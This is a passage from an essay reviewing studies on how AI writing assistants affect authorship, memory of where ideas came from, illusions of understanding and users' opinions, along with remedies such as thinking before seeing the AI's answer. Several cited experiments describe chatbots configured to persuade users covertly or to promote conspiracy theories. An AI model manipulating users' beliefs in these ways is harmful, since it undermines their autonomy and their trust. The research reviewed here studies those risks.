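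Their most useful objection for authorship is that the low sense of ownership may have been accurate. Someone who pasted in ChatGPT's sentences and says the essay isn't really theirs isn't mistaken. It is harder to say whether the 9 people who claimed full ownership were wrong, since some may have supplied the argument and used ChatGPT only for the wording. Being unable to quote a sentence doesn't settle this, because people can understand an argument without remembering its exact words. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have tested understanding better, but according to Stanković and colleagues did not report the results.

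People also claim authorship of text that they don't feel they own. Draxler and colleagues (2024) named this "the AI ghostwriter effect" after two experiments with 30 and 96 people. Participants generally did not consider themselves the owners of text an AI had written for them, but they did not publicly name the AI as an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text. The samples were small and the texts were short and personal, so researchers signing a paper might behave differently. These participants knew that an AI had written the text, so they could have followed a rule requiring them to disclose it.

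Such a rule does much less for people who no longer know which ideas came from them and which came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom work on solutions to eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Each person ended up with 40 ideas of a few words and a sentence about each. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, participants saw the 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on, and said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

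| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written a sentence about the AI's idea, they credited themselves with the idea about 60% of the time, so they did worse than if they had guessed at random. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and did not predict whether they were right.

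Participants also made the opposite error, often crediting the AI with their own ideas when it had written the sentence. A researcher who has an AI assistant draft their paper could therefore lose credit they deserve, even if everyone is honest.

The 79.3% for work done entirely with AI may reflect guesses based on writing style rather than better memory. Many participants said they had used the style of a sentence to work out where it came from. Someone who recognises a chatbot's prose can guess that the idea was the chatbot's too, but this strategy fails when the idea and the sentence have different sources. A statistical model of the answers is consistent with this explanation. It estimates that people actually remembered the source of an idea in only about two-fifths of the cases where they recognised the solution.

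The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for serious research. Participants had no stake in ocean plastic, and they had to paste the chatbot's words into a box where they could delete text but not type any. A researcher who has spent six months on the four-day week will remember more. But the worst result came when people took an idea from the assistant and wrote it up in their own words, which is a common way of working. Researchers in version 3 do the same if they write the paper themselves, and when they reread it a year later, they will see only their own prose.

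### Feeling that one understands

Well before language models were common, psychologists found that technology could inflate people's sense of what they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others to answer without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although nothing they had read could help them. Fisher, Goddu and Keil concluded from nine experiments that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads. The experiments measured people's beliefs about their knowledge and did not test how well they could explain anything.

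Calvisius Sabinus made an extreme version of this mistake when he thought he knew whatever his slaves had memorised. People could make it more easily with an AI assistant than with a search engine, because the assistant supplies a finished explanation that fits the question. The reader finds the explanation easy to follow and may take this as a sign that they could have produced it.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) apply the idea to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, which describes three illusions. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists believe they understand something better than they do. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In an illusion of objectivity, they believe that a tool has no standpoint,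 or represents all standpoints, when it reflects those of its data and the people who made it.

The researcher in version 3 could suffer from all three. They might read the assistant's clear account of why rested staff make fewer mistakes and mistakenly think they could judge whether the result would hold in a hospital. They might not notice that the assistant had considered only firms with published sales figures. And they might treat its preference for large trials as neutral when another economist would dispute it.

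The second illusion affects whole fields as well as individuals. If thousands of researchers use similar assistants, they may ask similar questions, and Mirończuk, summarising Messeri and Crockett, writes that this narrowing becomes harder to recognise. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice designers who used an image generator produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. This is some support, but the participants were beginners doing design work, and Messeri and Crockett argue their case without an experiment of their own. AI can also widen a field's ideas, as systems that find unexpected proofs show. Whether it does so for a particular researcher depends partly on whether they ask it for alternatives or for an answer.

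### Shifted opinions

An assistant might also change what people think without their noticing, so that they sincerely endorse its conclusion and regard it as their own. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to suggest arguments for one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey. The survey came straight after the writing, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

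When a chatbot argues openly, the effects can be large. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in almost 19,000 conversations and found that the AI was reliably more persuasive. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it.

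It isn't clear that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models instructed to argue for the theory substantially raised belief in it, just as models instructed to argue against it lowered belief. Participants the AI misled rated it as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than those it corrected.

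The best evidence against gradual influence comes from a longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

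Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because outside an experiment nobody can make users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that effects found in studies do not carry over to the real world. For politics, this is fairly convincing, because a chatbot can covertly persuade people only when the topic comes up, and most people seldom discuss a given economic policy with one.

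A researcher's situation differs from the covert condition because the researcher raises the topic, returns to it every day and asks the assistant what to conclude. They may also have no prior opinion about how much weight a small trial deserves. An assistant with a slant towards large trials could therefore influence them more than the 1 point suggests. But it may influence them less than the 21 points suggest, since it isn't trying to win an argument and they can read the trials themselves. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a research question.

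### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down against simply showing the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design forced them to think first, but they disliked the most effective designs the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, although they probably need the help least.

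If the researcher in version 3 answers first, they have to weigh the trials themselves, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save them. Doing this for only a sample takes less work and would leave a dated note of what they thought before they asked. That might also help with source confusion, though the experiment did not test memory.

Explanations can increase overreliance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the wrong answers came with explanations, and most people who read those answers still accepted them. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance in maze tasks if they made an answer easier to check. An explanation that quotes the passage where a trial reports its sales figures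 helps the reader check the answer, while a fluent paragraph about why large trials are better does not.

An assistant can challenge the user instead of explaining its answer. Mirończuk describes Advait Sarkar's proposal that AI should act as a provocateur, exposing assumptions and producing counterarguments, rather than as a secretary. Danry and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea with 204 people, who were better at judging whether an argument was valid when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated it directly. However, an assistant can also produce objections to a correct conclusion, and a researcher who defers too readily to its answers may also defer to its objections.

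In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more selective and not just more suspicious, but they still accepted most of its wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and feedback requires somebody who already knows the answer. A researcher screening papers could arrange this by mixing in some they have already judged, but nobody knows in advance whether a new conclusion is correct.

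Warnings are the lightest remedy for shifted opinions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The warning gave some protection, though such warnings could also put people off good arguments. Changing the model can avoid that problem. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the damage the model had done. This approach depends on whoever controls the model wanting it to be accurate, and an assistant that gives only accurate information can still weigh trials badly.

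None of these experiments dealt with memory. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a system that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Such a history can later show a researcher that an idea they remember as their own came from the assistant. Keeping it takes little effort once the system is running, but it records only the researcher's exchanges with the assistant, so it can't show how much the researcher understood.

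### Endorsing a conclusion one thinks one reached

A researcher might reply that none of this affects authorship. The conclusion is theirs now, they would say, wherever it came from, because they have considered it, believe it and will defend it in public. Paul Keating could have made a similar argument about the Redfern speech, which his speechwriter Don Watson drafted.

Keating knew that Don Watson had written the text, so he could read it over breakfast and ask himself whether he agreed. Source confusion removes this step, because people are much less likely to question work they believe they have already finished than claims made by someone else. A researcher who wrongly remembers weighing the trials will see no need to question the conclusion, and will endorse it because of an inquiry they never made.

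The endorsement is still a public commitment that the researcher must answer for. But readers take it as a sign that a person has judged the evidence, and in this case it adds nothing to the assistant's answer. The researcher can be misled in the same way if they ask the assistant again and mistake its repeated answer for agreement between two independent judgments.

Source confusion also undermines the comparison with Otto, who endorsed the address before he wrote it in his notebook. The researcher feels that they earlier endorsed the conclusion for good reasons, but they only read it.

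A researcher who forgets that a conclusion came from an assistant may still know that it is true, if the assistant was reliable. A defender of endorsement can point out that people often forget their sources without losing the knowledge. Hardly anyone remembers who taught them that Paris is the capital of France, but they still know it. The researcher, however, also falsely remembers working the conclusion out, which gives them confidence they haven't earned. Their statement "I worked this out" is sincere but false, so it can't support a claim to credit.

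Endorsing a conclusion counts for more when it follows a fresh examination of the evidence. Suppose the researcher has forgotten that the assistant chose the weighting, but rereads both trial reports before publishing. They notice that staff in the large trial rated their own productivity, and they change the conclusion. They can defend the new conclusion with reasons they have judged for themselves, and their mistake about where the old one came from no longer affects whether readers should believe what they publish.

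Misremembering where a conclusion came from still matters when deciding who did what. An examiner can test whether a researcher understands a conclusion by asking for the reasons, but a researcher asked where it came from may be confidently wrong. Disclosure statements can be wrong in the same way when authors write them from memory at submission, months after the work. An honest author may leave out the assistant's most important contribution because they remember it as their own, and only a record made at the time would show the mistake.
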